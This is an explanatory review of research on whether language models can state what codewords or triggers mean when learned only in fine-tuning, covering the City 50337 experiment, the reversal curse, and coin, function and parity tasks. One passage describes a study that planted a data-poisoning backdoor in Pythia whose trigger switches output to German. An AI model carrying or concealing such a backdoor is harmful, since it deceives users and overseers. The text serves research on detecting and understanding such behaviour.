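# Can language models say what a codeword or trigger means when they met it only in training?

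## What it means for a model to state something it learned only in training

A large language model learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text, and much of what it can tell a user was stated explicitly in that text. Researchers have also studied cases where the training data only imply a fact, yet the model can state it when asked. They invent a name, a word or a hidden cue and give it one consistent meaning across many training examples, without ever stating that meaning. They then ask the model what the name means, what behaviour it learned in training, or which cue triggers that behaviour.

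In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5, then an OpenAI chat model, on questions such as how far "City 50337" is from Sydney (16,900 km). The training data contained only facts of this kind and never included the city's real name. When the researchers asked what City 50337 was, the model could answer that it was Paris, and could also name the country and a typical food.

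"City 50337" is a *codeword*, an uninformative name whose meaning the model can learn only from its training data. The *latent* is the unstated fact that generated the data, in this case that City 50337 is Paris. The model's answer is a *self-report*, its own plain-language statement of what it learned or how it behaves.

### Evidence in the prompt and evidence in training

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for each piece of text, layer by layer, to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small, specific dataset. Each example changes the weights slightly to make the desired reply more probable. After fine-tuning, the model no longer has the examples, only the changes they made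 to its weights.

A model can get a fact it uses in an answer from its prompt or from its weights. Evans (2023) explained the difference with two premises, "A implies B" and "A", in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk on work from his own group and others. If both premises are in the prompt, the model can write out the step to B. If each was in a separate training document and the prompt contains only the question of whether B is true, the model has to get the premises from its weights. *Out-of-context reasoning* means drawing a conclusion from training data that is not in the prompt, without writing out reasoning steps.

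Evans suggested two ways this might happen. The model might retrieve the premises and combine them in its activations while computing the answer, or training might already have combined them, so that the model retrieves only the conclusion. Nobody can read the reasoning in either case, which is why the subject interests safety researchers. Deleting a dangerous fact from the training data is less effective if a model can infer it from traces that remain in the data.

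Treutlein and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition. Let z be the latent. One procedure, φ_T, generates training documents D that depend on z, and a different procedure, φ_E, generates test questions Q that also depend on z:

D ~ φ_T(z),  Q ~ φ_E(z)

The questions must differ in form from the documents, and no document may appear in the prompt at test time. A model should also be able to do well on Q only if it has learned z from D. In the Paris case, z is the city's identity, φ_T produces distance questions, and φ_E produces questions about countries and food. The most direct test is to ask the model for z.

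Treutlein and colleagues ran a rough test of whether the model works out the city only when asked, by recalling a few distances. They put up to 200 training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt and allowed no written reasoning. On all five tasks, this gave worse results than fine-tuning. They concluded that the model probably learns the latent information, such as the city's identity, during fine-tuning. That seems reasonable, though they had picked the tasks to demonstrate learning from training data, and GPT-4 made better use of documents in the prompt in their preliminary runs.

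### Facts that training states and facts it only implies

The Paris experiment is *inductive* because no single document contains the answer, so the model has to combine information from many. In a *deductive* experiment, the training data contain the fact explicitly, and the test is whether the model can act on it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) wrote descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's telephone calling code, and Raccoon replies with an antonym. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (weights), on the descriptions alone, with no examples of the chatbots' replies. To pass the test, the model had to answer an ordinary English question in German when asked to reply as Pangolin.

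After fine-tuning on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots. Before fine-tuning it scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in their automatic scoring. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine information from two training documents. The best score on this version was 9%.

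Even the smallest models in the study could recite the descriptions, given enough data, but acting on them was harder. Inductive experiments work in the opposite direction, training a model to perform a task, such as predicting a distance, and then testing whether it can describe what it has been doing.

Newer models do better at the deductive form. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on the source code of functions without showing it any of their outputs. If the training also included other functions with both code and worked examples, one listing of a function's code could replace up to 100 worked examples. The model was still less reliable at running code from memory than code given in the prompt.

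### Triggers, and the direction of a question

Some experiments train a model to behave differently under a certain condition instead of teaching it what a name means. A *backdoor* is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, which can be a word, a phrase or some condition that the input meets. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor built into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by mixing doctored texts into its training data. The model switched from English to German almost every time the trigger appeared. The researchers also tested it without the trigger and with a similar-looking but different string, and near misses did not set off the backdoor. The model can therefore recognise a trigger quite precisely, but these tests don't show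 whether it can name the trigger.

A *forward question* gives the codeword or trigger and asks for its meaning or effect, such as "What is City 50337?" or "What happens after this phrase?" A *reverse question* gives the meaning or behaviour and asks for the codeword or trigger, such as "Which code stands for Paris?" or "Which phrase triggers the German output?" A person who can answer one can usually answer the other, but language models often cannot. Researchers call this failure the *reversal curse*, because a model trained on "A is B" often fails at "B is A".

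*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used invented celebrities to show that a model trained on a fact in one order can fail to state it in the other. One training sentence read "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and each such fact came in 30 paraphrases that all put the name first. GPT-3 gave the exact description 50.0% of the time when asked about a person by name, but gave the right name 0.0% of the time when asked who fitted the description. When training put the description first, it scored 96.7% in that order and 0.1% in reverse. The researchers also looked for partial knowledge, but the correct name was no more probable than a random one at any model size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

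Those numbers are from 2023, and the model was already old then. The same paper has a less controlled result for GPT-4, which could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put the whole celebrity dataset into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and got nearly perfect reversals, whereas fine-tuning on the same data gave almost none. They found some reversal after fine-tuning when the facts were part of a larger set of related facts, perhaps because other sentences gave the model another way to reach the answer.

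The reversal curse also appears in newer models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and got close to 0% on reversals with ordinary next-token training. Accuracy on the celebrity data rose to 45% when they put a copy of each training sentence, with some words blanked out, before the original, so that the model sometimes had to restore the name after seeing the description. When they never blanked out the name, accuracy fell back to 0%. Even where reversal worked, the model seemed to store the two directions separately. A simple classifier could not distinguish the shift in Gemma's activations between a fact and its reverse from the shift between that fact and an unrelated one.

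Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an easier fix in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, with no reversed facts, and raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversals from near zero to about 50%. They also proved that, in a simplified one-layer network, training on forward facts alone leaves the correct reversed answer exactly tied with the other candidates of its kind, and that the identity sentences break the tie in its favour. These sentences do train the model to predict "Alice", but only from her own name and never from her husband's.

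Researchers disagree about what causes reversal failures. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes them to the left-to-right order of training, because they largely disappeared once models had seen facts in both orders. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that the network does not keep a consistent and separate representation of each concept. Training order is probably not the only cause. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which reversal failures persist in diffusion language models, which can fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right.

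The practical consequence for codewords and triggers is much the same under either account. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models only on the assistant's replies, and "City 50337" appeared in the user's message, so the model was trained thousands of times to respond to the codeword but never to produce it. The same is true of a trigger in the user's message of such a dataset. The direct remedy is *reversal training*, which adds examples with question and answer swapped. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader version that also trains on every text in reversed order, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact.

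### Adapters and steering vectors

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive. Many experiments use a *LoRA adapter* instead, a small set of added weights that researchers train while the original model stays frozen. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method, whose name is short for low-rank adaptation. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights W₀, the adapter adds a second product:

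h = W₀x + BAx

The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them back to full width. The number r is the adapter's *rank*, a measure of its size. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, which matches the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. Adapters reduced the file that Hu and colleagues had to store for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A *reporting adapter* is a LoRA adapter trained to make a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. The description may be a *hallucinated report*, in which the model confidently describes a behaviour it does not have.

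A *steering vector*, smaller still, is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour without changing its weights. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made one by running the words "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recording the activations at one layer and subtracting those for "Hate" from those for "Love". They scaled the difference and added it at that layer while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered one with "you are so beautiful". Researchers can also train a steering vector, as they would train weights. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, did this for codewords and added the vector only at the codeword's own tokens.

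### How researchers score an answer

The most direct measure is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. For a one-token answer, researchers can get this directly from the model's output. For longer answers, Treutlein and colleagues sampled many replies and counted how often the correct answer appeared. They averaged the results over several fine-tuned copies of the model because results vary between runs.

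A raw probability means little without a baseline. The model before fine-tuning is a poor one, because it often refuses to say what a meaningless code stands for, and any fine-tuned model looks good against a score near zero. A model can also be right by luck. For another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the inputs and outputs of 19 functions, each under its own codeword. When asked to define one of them, a model may sometimes answer "x + 14" regardless of its training, and it will be right whenever that happens to be the function.

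A model can learn the set of 19 function definitions without learning which codeword goes with which. To test for this, a shuffled baseline keeps "x + 14" as the target answer, but the questions use the other functions' codewords. The baseline score is how often the model gives that answer anyway. A model that knows only the set of definitions scores 1/19, or about 5%, on both the real and the shuffled questions, so only a score above the baseline shows that the model has tied this codeword to this meaning. The baseline can drop below 1/19 if the model sometimes gives irrelevant replies, which makes it easier to beat.

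Descriptions of a behaviour are harder to mark because they can be worded in many acceptable ways. Researchers often use a second language model, an *LLM judge*, to mark them. Turner and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rate whether a text was about a given topic, and Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort replies into compliance and refusal. A judge can mark thousands of answers, but a lenient one will give credit for a vague description that would fit almost any model. To measure how much of a score comes from that leniency, researchers can use the same judge and instructions to mark answers from models that never had the behaviour.

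## City 50337: naming a city from its distances

The Paris example comes from Locations, one of five tasks in *Connecting the Dots*. The experiment dates from mid-2024, and its main model, GPT-3.5, was not OpenAI's best even then. The experiment is still an unusually clear case of a model naming what a codeword stands for, because anyone can use a globe to check how much each training example reveals about the city.

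### Building the training data

Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with codes made of "City" and a random five-digit number. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with different numbers, so that a lucky choice of numbers could not explain the results. The known cities, the wording of the questions and the order of the examples also varied between copies.

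About half the examples were questions about distance, such as the one between Santiago and City 50337 (11,800 km). The other half were questions about compass direction, with replies such as "City 50337 is North of Kinshasa". These replies repeat the code, so the model got some practice at writing "City 50337", but only by copying it from the question.

Each hidden city has 5,000 examples, made by combining 500 known cities, two kinds of question and five wordings. Comparisons among the hidden cities add 45 examples per city, for a total of 25,225 across all five.

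The researchers made several choices to block shortcuts. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, because a model told that City 50337 is close to Versailles could easily guess the answer. They shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km either way, converted about half of them to miles and rounded to the nearest hundred. A model could otherwise have matched a figure to one it had memorised from the web. They also picked a country at random before picking a city in it, so that countries with many cities wouldn't dominate the data.

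The researchers trained the models on each example only once. They don't say why, but a single pass leaves less opportunity for rote memorisation, and the five wordings already repeated each fact.

Every training example and every test question began with the same instruction. It described a GPS company that gives cities ID numbers, and an assistant with access to their real names. The model therefore only had to work out which real city City 50337 was, not that it was a city or that it had another name.

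### What a distance gives away

On a sphere of radius R, the distance between two places with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂ is:

d = R · arccos(sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos(λ₁ − λ₂))

Paris is at 48.86°N, 2.35°E and Reykjavik at 64.15°N, 21.94°W. With R = 6,371 km, they are about 2,230 km apart. Someone who knows only that distance can draw a circle around Reykjavik, but the circle passes through the open Atlantic and the Arctic Ocean as well as Paris. Cairo (30.04°N, 31.24°E) is 3,210 km from Paris, and a circle with that radius around Cairo crosses the first one at just two points, Paris and a spot in the Baltic Sea off the Swedish island of Öland.

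A third distance decides between them. Moscow (55.76°N, 37.62°E) is 2,490 km from Paris but only 1,240 km from the point in the Baltic.

| Distance from | Paris | Point in the Baltic | Stockholm | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik | 2,230 km | 2,230 km | 2,130 km | 2,130 km |
| Cairo | 3,210 km | 3,210 km | 3,400 km | 3,210 km |
| Moscow | 2,490 km | 1,240 km | 1,230 km | 2,250 km |

Noise makes the real task harder. A training example might give the distance from Reykjavik as anything from 2,000 to 2,400 km, so each circle becomes a ring about 500 km wide. With two such rings, Stockholm is still a candidate. Adding the distance from Moscow rules out Stockholm, but if that noisy figure happened to be 2,400 km, Brussels would still fit. The errors cancel out only over many more cities, which is one reason to have 500 of them.

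No single document identifies City 50337. A reply of 2,200 km from Reykjavik narrows the location only to a ring of almost 7 million square kilometres, and "north of Kinshasa" leaves most of the world's land. No document compares City 50337 with a known city in western Europe. That absence is an odd clue, but a model would have to notice it across thousands of examples too.

### What the models could answer

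The researchers first tested the trained skill on cities that the models had not seen in fine-tuning. They sampled 100 replies to each distance question, took the median and compared it with the true distance. For cities more than 2,000 km away, the error averaged 283 km across the ten models. Accuracy on direction questions was 100%.

The models were less accurate for distances under 2,000 km, including the distance from City 50337 to Paris itself, which should be zero. The researchers attribute this to the models having trouble producing distances outside the range they were trained on.

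They then asked, "What city encodes to City 50337?" and told the model to reply with just the name. Averaged over the five cities and ten models, 56% of valid answers, which exclude refusals, named the right city.

The multiple-choice questions had five options each. The researchers asked every question in all 120 possible orders, because models can favour a particular letter or position. They also varied the wrong answers:

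- the other four hidden cities, which are all famous;
- the largest cities in the world, such as Shanghai and Istanbul;
- capitals of nearby countries, which for Paris were Amsterdam, Luxembourg, Berlin and London;
- other cities in the same country, such as Marseille and Lyon.

If the answer options are France and its nearest neighbours, even an untrained model tends to choose France, the country in the middle. The researchers therefore used the countries around Belgium, which include France but don't surround it. With these close alternatives, the fine-tuned models still chose the right country and city more often than the untrained model did.

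The researchers also asked reverse questions, such as which of five codes stands for a city in France, and the models often chose correctly. Choosing a code is easier than producing one from memory because the question lists all five.

### Why the food question takes two steps

Another question asked for a common food in City 50337. For Paris, the options included boeuf bourguignon, beef Wellington and a Dutch cheese snack. The fine-tuning data never mentions food, so the model has to use what it learned in fine-tuning to connect the code to France, then use what it already knew to connect France to a dish. The researchers used only dishes that GPT-3.5 could match to the right country, so that a wrong answer would not simply mean the model didn't know where a dish came from.

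The models gave the correct dish 57% probability when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%. If a model knew the answer in some cases and guessed at random in the rest, 57% would mean it knew the answer about 46% of the time, so the result is not really better than the 56% for naming the city.

Answering in two steps without writing anything down was hard for models of that period. On a set of two-step questions from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, and Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer Google model, got 60%. Those questions were harder than choosing one dish out of five, though. Paris is also strongly associated with French food, so GPT-3.5 may not have needed the intermediate step of "France".

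### Guessing, recalling or storing

A model that had learned nothing about the individual codes might still answer "Paris" often because Paris is famous, but it would give the same mix of answers for every code. So would a model that knew the five cities but not which code belonged to which. As with the 19 functions, neither could average better than chance, which here is 20%. The fine-tuned models scored 56%.

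Fame does matter, though. When Treutlein and colleagues made Ankara the hidden city, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Yet it could tell London from Paris, and both pairs of cities are about 350 km apart. The difference is that London and Paris are both famous, whereas Istanbul is much better known than Ankara. One way to describe this is with Bayes' rule:

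P(city | data) ∝ P(data | city) × P(city)

The last term is how likely the city was before anyone looked at the distances. Someone who applied the rule correctly to hundreds of distances would choose Ankara, because the distances would outweigh any initial preference for Istanbul. GPT-3.5 gave that preference too much weight. The researchers chose five large, well-known cities to avoid this problem, so the 56% result is for favourable cases and would probably be much lower for a random town.

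Another possibility is that the model recalls some of its training examples when it reads the question and works out the city from them. This is unlikely for GPT-3.5, which did no better than its baseline on Locations even when the training examples were in the prompt. Newer models are better at reasoning without writing out the steps, so this explanation could still hold for them.

If training had taught the model which city the code stood for, the model should be able to answer many kinds of questions about that city, and to a fair extent it could. GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris, including roughly where it is. Training plausibly strengthens the link between "City 50337" and that knowledge because doing so improves thousands of predictions at once, while memorising one distance improves only a few. jacob_drori's *There is a globe in your LLM* describes an experiment by Gurnee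 and Tegmark (2023) in which simple linear probes could read a landmark's latitude and longitude from the activations of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. If GPT-3.5 has a similar internal map, fine-tuning would only have to add a new label to it.

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) likewise suggests that some of the reasoning in inductive cases could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data.

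If a model treats City 50337 as another name for Paris, it should know that London is close, so its errors on short distances are harder to explain. They may well come from a lack of training on short distances, since nearly every distance in training was around 2,000 km or more. But the model may also have learned to predict distances partly without using its knowledge of Paris. Asking the same fine-tuned models for distances from "Paris" by name would help to settle this, because if lack of training is the cause, they should make errors there too.

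A later experiment makes the separate route look more likely. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small models from scratch on seven geometry tasks involving 5,075 real cities, which appeared only as ID numbers. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned a model on one task at a time. After training on distances, the model could use the new cities only for distances. Training on angles improved its answers about them on all the tasks.

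Fine-tuning on distances together with another task even gave worse results than fine-tuning on the better of the two tasks alone. The new cities were outside the model's internal map, and the coordinates read from its activations had errors nearly ten times as large as when the fine-tuning left distances out. A model that had the invented cities in its data from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the middle of the ocean did not cause the errors.

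Park's models, though, were tiny and had never seen ordinary text. They also had to add a new place, while GPT-3.5 had to connect a new name to a place it already knew. So the experiment doesn't contradict the Paris result, but it shows that a model can become good at predicting distances without learning anything it can use elsewhere. Half of the Locations data consisted of directions, which the published summary doesn't mention but which may have helped.

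Wang and colleagues (2025) seem to have published the only repeat of Locations on a newer model, Gemma 3 12B, which gave some correct answers when the hidden city was Tokyo. Nobody appears to have published a repeat on a 2026 model. The 56% is therefore weak evidence of what current models can do, and they would probably do better, given how far they have improved at related tasks.

### Censored facts and leftover hints

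Treutlein and colleagues designed the experiment out of concern that a model could infer facts deleted from its training data. A developer might remove every explicit statement of how to make a pathogen, but hints would remain in other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. In the experiment, the city's name stands for the deleted fact and the distances stand for the hints.

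Studies of ordinary facts suggest that a model can still learn some facts after the sentences stating them are deleted from its training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed facts from Persian text before training a model on it. When only the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact were deleted, the model still got 30.1% right on a measure of facts not carried over from English. Deleting every sentence about the subject lowered this to 24.4%, almost the same as the English base model's 24.1%. *Rewriting History* (2025) edited training documents and retrained models on them, and there too, documents that did not name both halves of a fact seemed to help teach it.

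That falls short of inferring a secret from scattered evidence. A sentence can convey a fact without naming both halves, for instance by using a pronoun, and a model can also guess. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled facts whose two halves never appeared together in the training text. Christoph and colleagues attributed this partly to related facts and partly to the models' existing preference for certain answers, which is much the same as the problem with Istanbul and Ankara.

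Locations says that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, where the reasoning would be far more complex. Its models had thousands of consistent examples about each city, always under the same code, and were told that the code stood for a real place. Hints about a dangerous fact would be fewer, more varied and buried among irrelevant documents. The paper adds that variety might also help, since ordinary training data approach a subject from more angles than a list of distances does.

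## Coins, functions and hidden bits: what other codewords show

Paris was an easy meaning for GPT-3.5 to state because its earlier training had covered the city's name and many facts about it, and the model tended to guess famous cities anyway. The other four tasks in *Connecting the Dots* lack some of these advantages. Three use codewords for an arithmetic rule, the bias of a coin, or a 0 or 1 that can't be inferred from any single training example, and the fourth uses no codeword.

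### Functions: putting a rule into words

Treutlein and colleagues gave their 19 arithmetic functions random names of six lowercase letters. Each training example was a short Python program that applied a function to a number between −99 and 98, and the model had to give the printed result. One program computed kwoats(−75), and the answer was −19.

The function kwoats divides by 4 and rounds down, but adding 56 would give the same answer, so one example is not enough to identify the rule. Two often are. If a rule has the form f(x) = ax + b, then:

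a = (f(x₂) − f(x₁)) / (x₂ − x₁),  b = f(x₁) − a·x₁

With f(10) = 32 and f(20) = 62, a is 3 and b is 2, but the model had far more evidence than these two values. About half of the 96,000 training examples were single function calls, which works out to 13 for each pair of function and input. The other half combined functions from a set of eight, for instance by applying one to another's output. The remaining 11 functions never appeared in combinations.

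The researchers then asked questions such as "What function does gtipfi compute?" and ran the Python definition that the model wrote, so any correct wording counted. GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with affine functions, which multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2 and −5x + 3. This may be because the model has to get two numbers right instead of one. Lack of evidence can't explain it, since two examples are enough to determine such a function.

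Even similar functions had different results. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time and x + 5 essentially never. For x + 5 it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, which is the right kind of rule with the wrong constant. The researchers don't know why, and warn that scores for individual functions are noisy. Some failures occurred because a function's random name happened to begin with "py", which sometimes led the model to print the memory address that Python displays for a function instead of a definition.

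GPT-3.5 must have seen rules like x − 1 many times before fine-tuning. To test less familiar rules, the researchers repeated the experiment with ones that add or subtract larger numbers, and the model could define even x + 883. In an online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, Steven Byrnes argued that this is unsurprising because a model that can discuss x − 176 when a user types it must already represent that rule internally, so fine-tuning only has to connect the new name to it. He doubted that "reasoning" was the right word for this.

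One of the researchers replied that the models were much more reliable at predicting outputs than at stating definitions. Treutlein then checked whether models that predicted a function well outside the training range also defined it well, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. One model did well on the function 1.75x within the training range and scored 82% outside it, but when asked for a definition, it gave answers such as 2x, 3.5x and 1.5x. A model can evidently connect a name to a rule well enough to calculate with it and still fail to state the rule.

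This gap also appears outside fine-tuning. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), researchers put a few points from an unknown function in the prompt. The model's predictions for other points could follow a clear straight-line or steadily rising pattern even when the model failed to describe that pattern reliably in words.

Combining functions was even harder. On the functions that had never appeared in combinations, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to another's output, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract two outputs. The task was otherwise too hard, so the researchers trained the model on this format using the other eight functions, which they did for no other test in the study. They also restricted the inputs to numbers between −15 and 14.

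### Coins: a meaning that takes a hundred examples

A single flip says little about a coin's bias, so a model can learn the bias only by combining many examples. The Coins task used four coins with names such as KLS. Two were fair, one was biased towards heads and one towards tails. The biased coins landed on their more likely side 80% of the time for half the models and 70% for the other half. Each training example was a small program whose output depended on one flip.

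How many flips does it take to tell 0.7 from 0.8? Suppose both are equally likely at first. After n flips, the number of heads has an approximately normal distribution:

- if the bias is 0.7, the mean is 0.7n and the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3 × n) ≈ 0.458√n;
- if the bias is 0.8, the mean is 0.8n and the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 × n) = 0.4√n.

A sensible rule is to answer "0.8" if the number of heads is above some cut-off between the two means. For a 10% chance of error either way, the cut-off has to be 1.28 standard deviations from each mean. The gap between the means must cover both distances:

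0.1n = 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4)√n

This gives √n ≈ 11, so n ≈ 121, with the cut-off at about 75% heads. The exact calculation in *Connecting the Dots* gives 122 flips, or 200 for 95% confidence. Each coin had 1,500 training examples, which was plenty of evidence.

The researchers asked the models whether 100 flips of KLS were more likely to have produced 70 heads or 80. Every model preferred 80, including those trained on 70% coins, but models trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly. Using the strength of that preference, the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The probability of separating the GPT-4 models, four trained on each type of coin, this cleanly and in the right direction by chance is 1 in 70.

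The models therefore retained information from many flips, but a user who simply asked a model about a 70% coin would probably get the wrong answer.

The wrong answer may be an accurate self-report. The models' predictions for single flips were much more biased than the training data. Coins that landed heads 70% of the time got a probability of about 0.82 on average, and those that landed heads 80% of the time got about 0.97. A model that gives a 70% coin an 82% chance of heads describes its own prediction more accurately by answering 80 than 70. The researchers tested this idea by rescoring the answers against these learned biases, but the results were inconclusive. Scores on the multiple-choice question did not change. On a question that asked for the probability itself, GPT-3.5 did worse and GPT-4 did better.

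It is odd that the models learned such extreme values. Training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For an 80% coin, the average penalty is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.50. At 0.97 it is 0.73, higher than the 0.69 for treating the coin as fair. The researchers suggest that the cause may be earlier training on human feedback, which tends to make chat models overconfident, or some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

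Models can also exaggerate a bias without any fine-tuning. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 coin flips, one per turn, and asked them to predict the next. Larger models often gave probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 than the flips justified, while smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), small open models began with a preference for heads, then moved towards the true bias roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. However, they gave recent flips extra weight and had not fully reached the true bias after 100 flips. Both experiments measured the models' predictions, not their descriptions of the coin.

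Vaguer questions about the coins were easier. GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline at saying which side a biased coin favoured and at betting accordingly. But it could not tell a biased coin from a fair one when asked directly, even though knowing which side a coin favours implies knowing that it is biased. GPT-4 did very well on both kinds of question.

### Parity: bits that no example shows alone

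In the Parity task, each codeword stands for a hidden 0 or 1. A training example adds several of these bits together and gives only the parity of the sum, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose there are three bits, X1 = 1, X2 = 0 and X3 = 0. A solver who doesn't know them begins with eight possibilities and can rule them out like this:

| Training example | Values of X1, X2, X3 still possible |
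|---|---|
| X1 + X2 is odd | 100, 101, 010, 011 |
| X2 + X3 is even | 100, 011 |
| X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | 100 |

The third example is essential because the first two cannot distinguish 100 from its opposite, 011. Both use sums with an even number of terms, and flipping every bit never changes the parity of such a sum.

The actual task had eight bits and 32,000 training examples, each a sum of four, five or six terms. The model could learn which bits were 1 and which were 0 only from the sums of five. Training also offers little reward for getting close, because a model with seven bits right and one wrong would give the correct parity only about 62% of the time.

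When asked for the value of one bit, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer an average probability of 80%. Random guessing would give 50%, and a model that had learned 60% of the bits and guessed the rest would average 80%. Neither digit is famous the way Paris is, and half the bits were 1, so favoring one digit would not have helped. The model could also use the bits in other tasks, such as deciding which of two words a program would print. For several of these tests, the researchers first had to give the model worked examples with other variables, because after so much training on 0s and 1s it tended to answer everything with 0 or 1.

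### What a name contributes

City 50337, kwoats and KLS are all names that the model can attach a meaning to. They also hint at what there is to learn, since a function's name implies that it refers to a single function. Treutlein and colleagues designed the Mixture of Functions task to remove both kinds of help.

Each model was trained on two functions from a list of five: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x mod 2 (the remainder after dividing by 2) and x/2 rounded down. Each training example began with a generic instruction such as "Map the input to the output" and then gave three inputs and outputs from one of the two functions, chosen at random. Nothing named the functions or indicated that there were two. On the first input the model could only divide its probability between two possible outputs, but after that the earlier outputs showed which function was in use. GPT-3.5 learned to do this almost perfectly.

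The model was given a list of all five functions and had to choose every one that the examples could have used. An answer counted only if it named exactly the right two. GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline but still scored poorly. It could also often say how many functions there were and give the largest or smallest possible output for a given input.

So a model can report on something it learned without a codeword, but these questions still contained a cue. The researchers began them with a training prompt with the outputs blanked out, because this improved the answers. Byrnes suggested that fine-tuning could attach the functions to the prompt's format just as it attaches a rule to a name, and the researchers agree that the model was probably relying on the format.

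The poor score doesn't show how much a name helps, because Mixture differs from Functions in other ways too. The model has to identify two rules instead of one, and gets no credit for finding only one. It had more practice, though, seeing each input and output about 45 times per function, compared with 13 in Functions. A cleaner test would train a model on a single unnamed function and ask the same questions as in Functions.

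### The same examples in the prompt, and a larger model

GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning, though it was better at composing functions. With the examples in its prompt, it beat the baselines on Functions and Mixture but essentially failed to beat them on Coins and Parity, as on Locations.

Fine-tuning used many more examples than prompting, up to 32,000 for a single question, but a lack of evidence was probably not the main problem with prompting. Two hundred flips are enough to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 95% confidence, and a few dozen sums would normally determine all eight parity bits. Going from 10 examples to 200 helped little or not at all. With 200 sums in its prompt, GPT-3.5 couldn't even predict the parity of another sum.

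The model lacked a way to work through the evidence, because it had to solve a system of equations without writing out its reasoning. Fine-tuning spreads that work over hundreds or thousands of updates to the weights. A current model that could write out its steps would solve eight parity equations easily. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether prompts or training are better for learning in general, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. They also made no special effort to improve the prompts. With examples in its prompt, the newer GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 on Locations, though still not as well as a fine-tuned model.

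By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues, who also tested reversals, found that Gemini made simple deductions from made-up facts much better when the facts were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. These deductions require combining only two explicit premises, whereas a coin's bias has to be inferred from hundreds of examples. That difference may explain why the two studies disagree, though they also used different models.

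*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) aimed for a fairer comparison by using artificial languages with known grammars. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the language the model had learned, and the two did equally well on strings unlike those in training.

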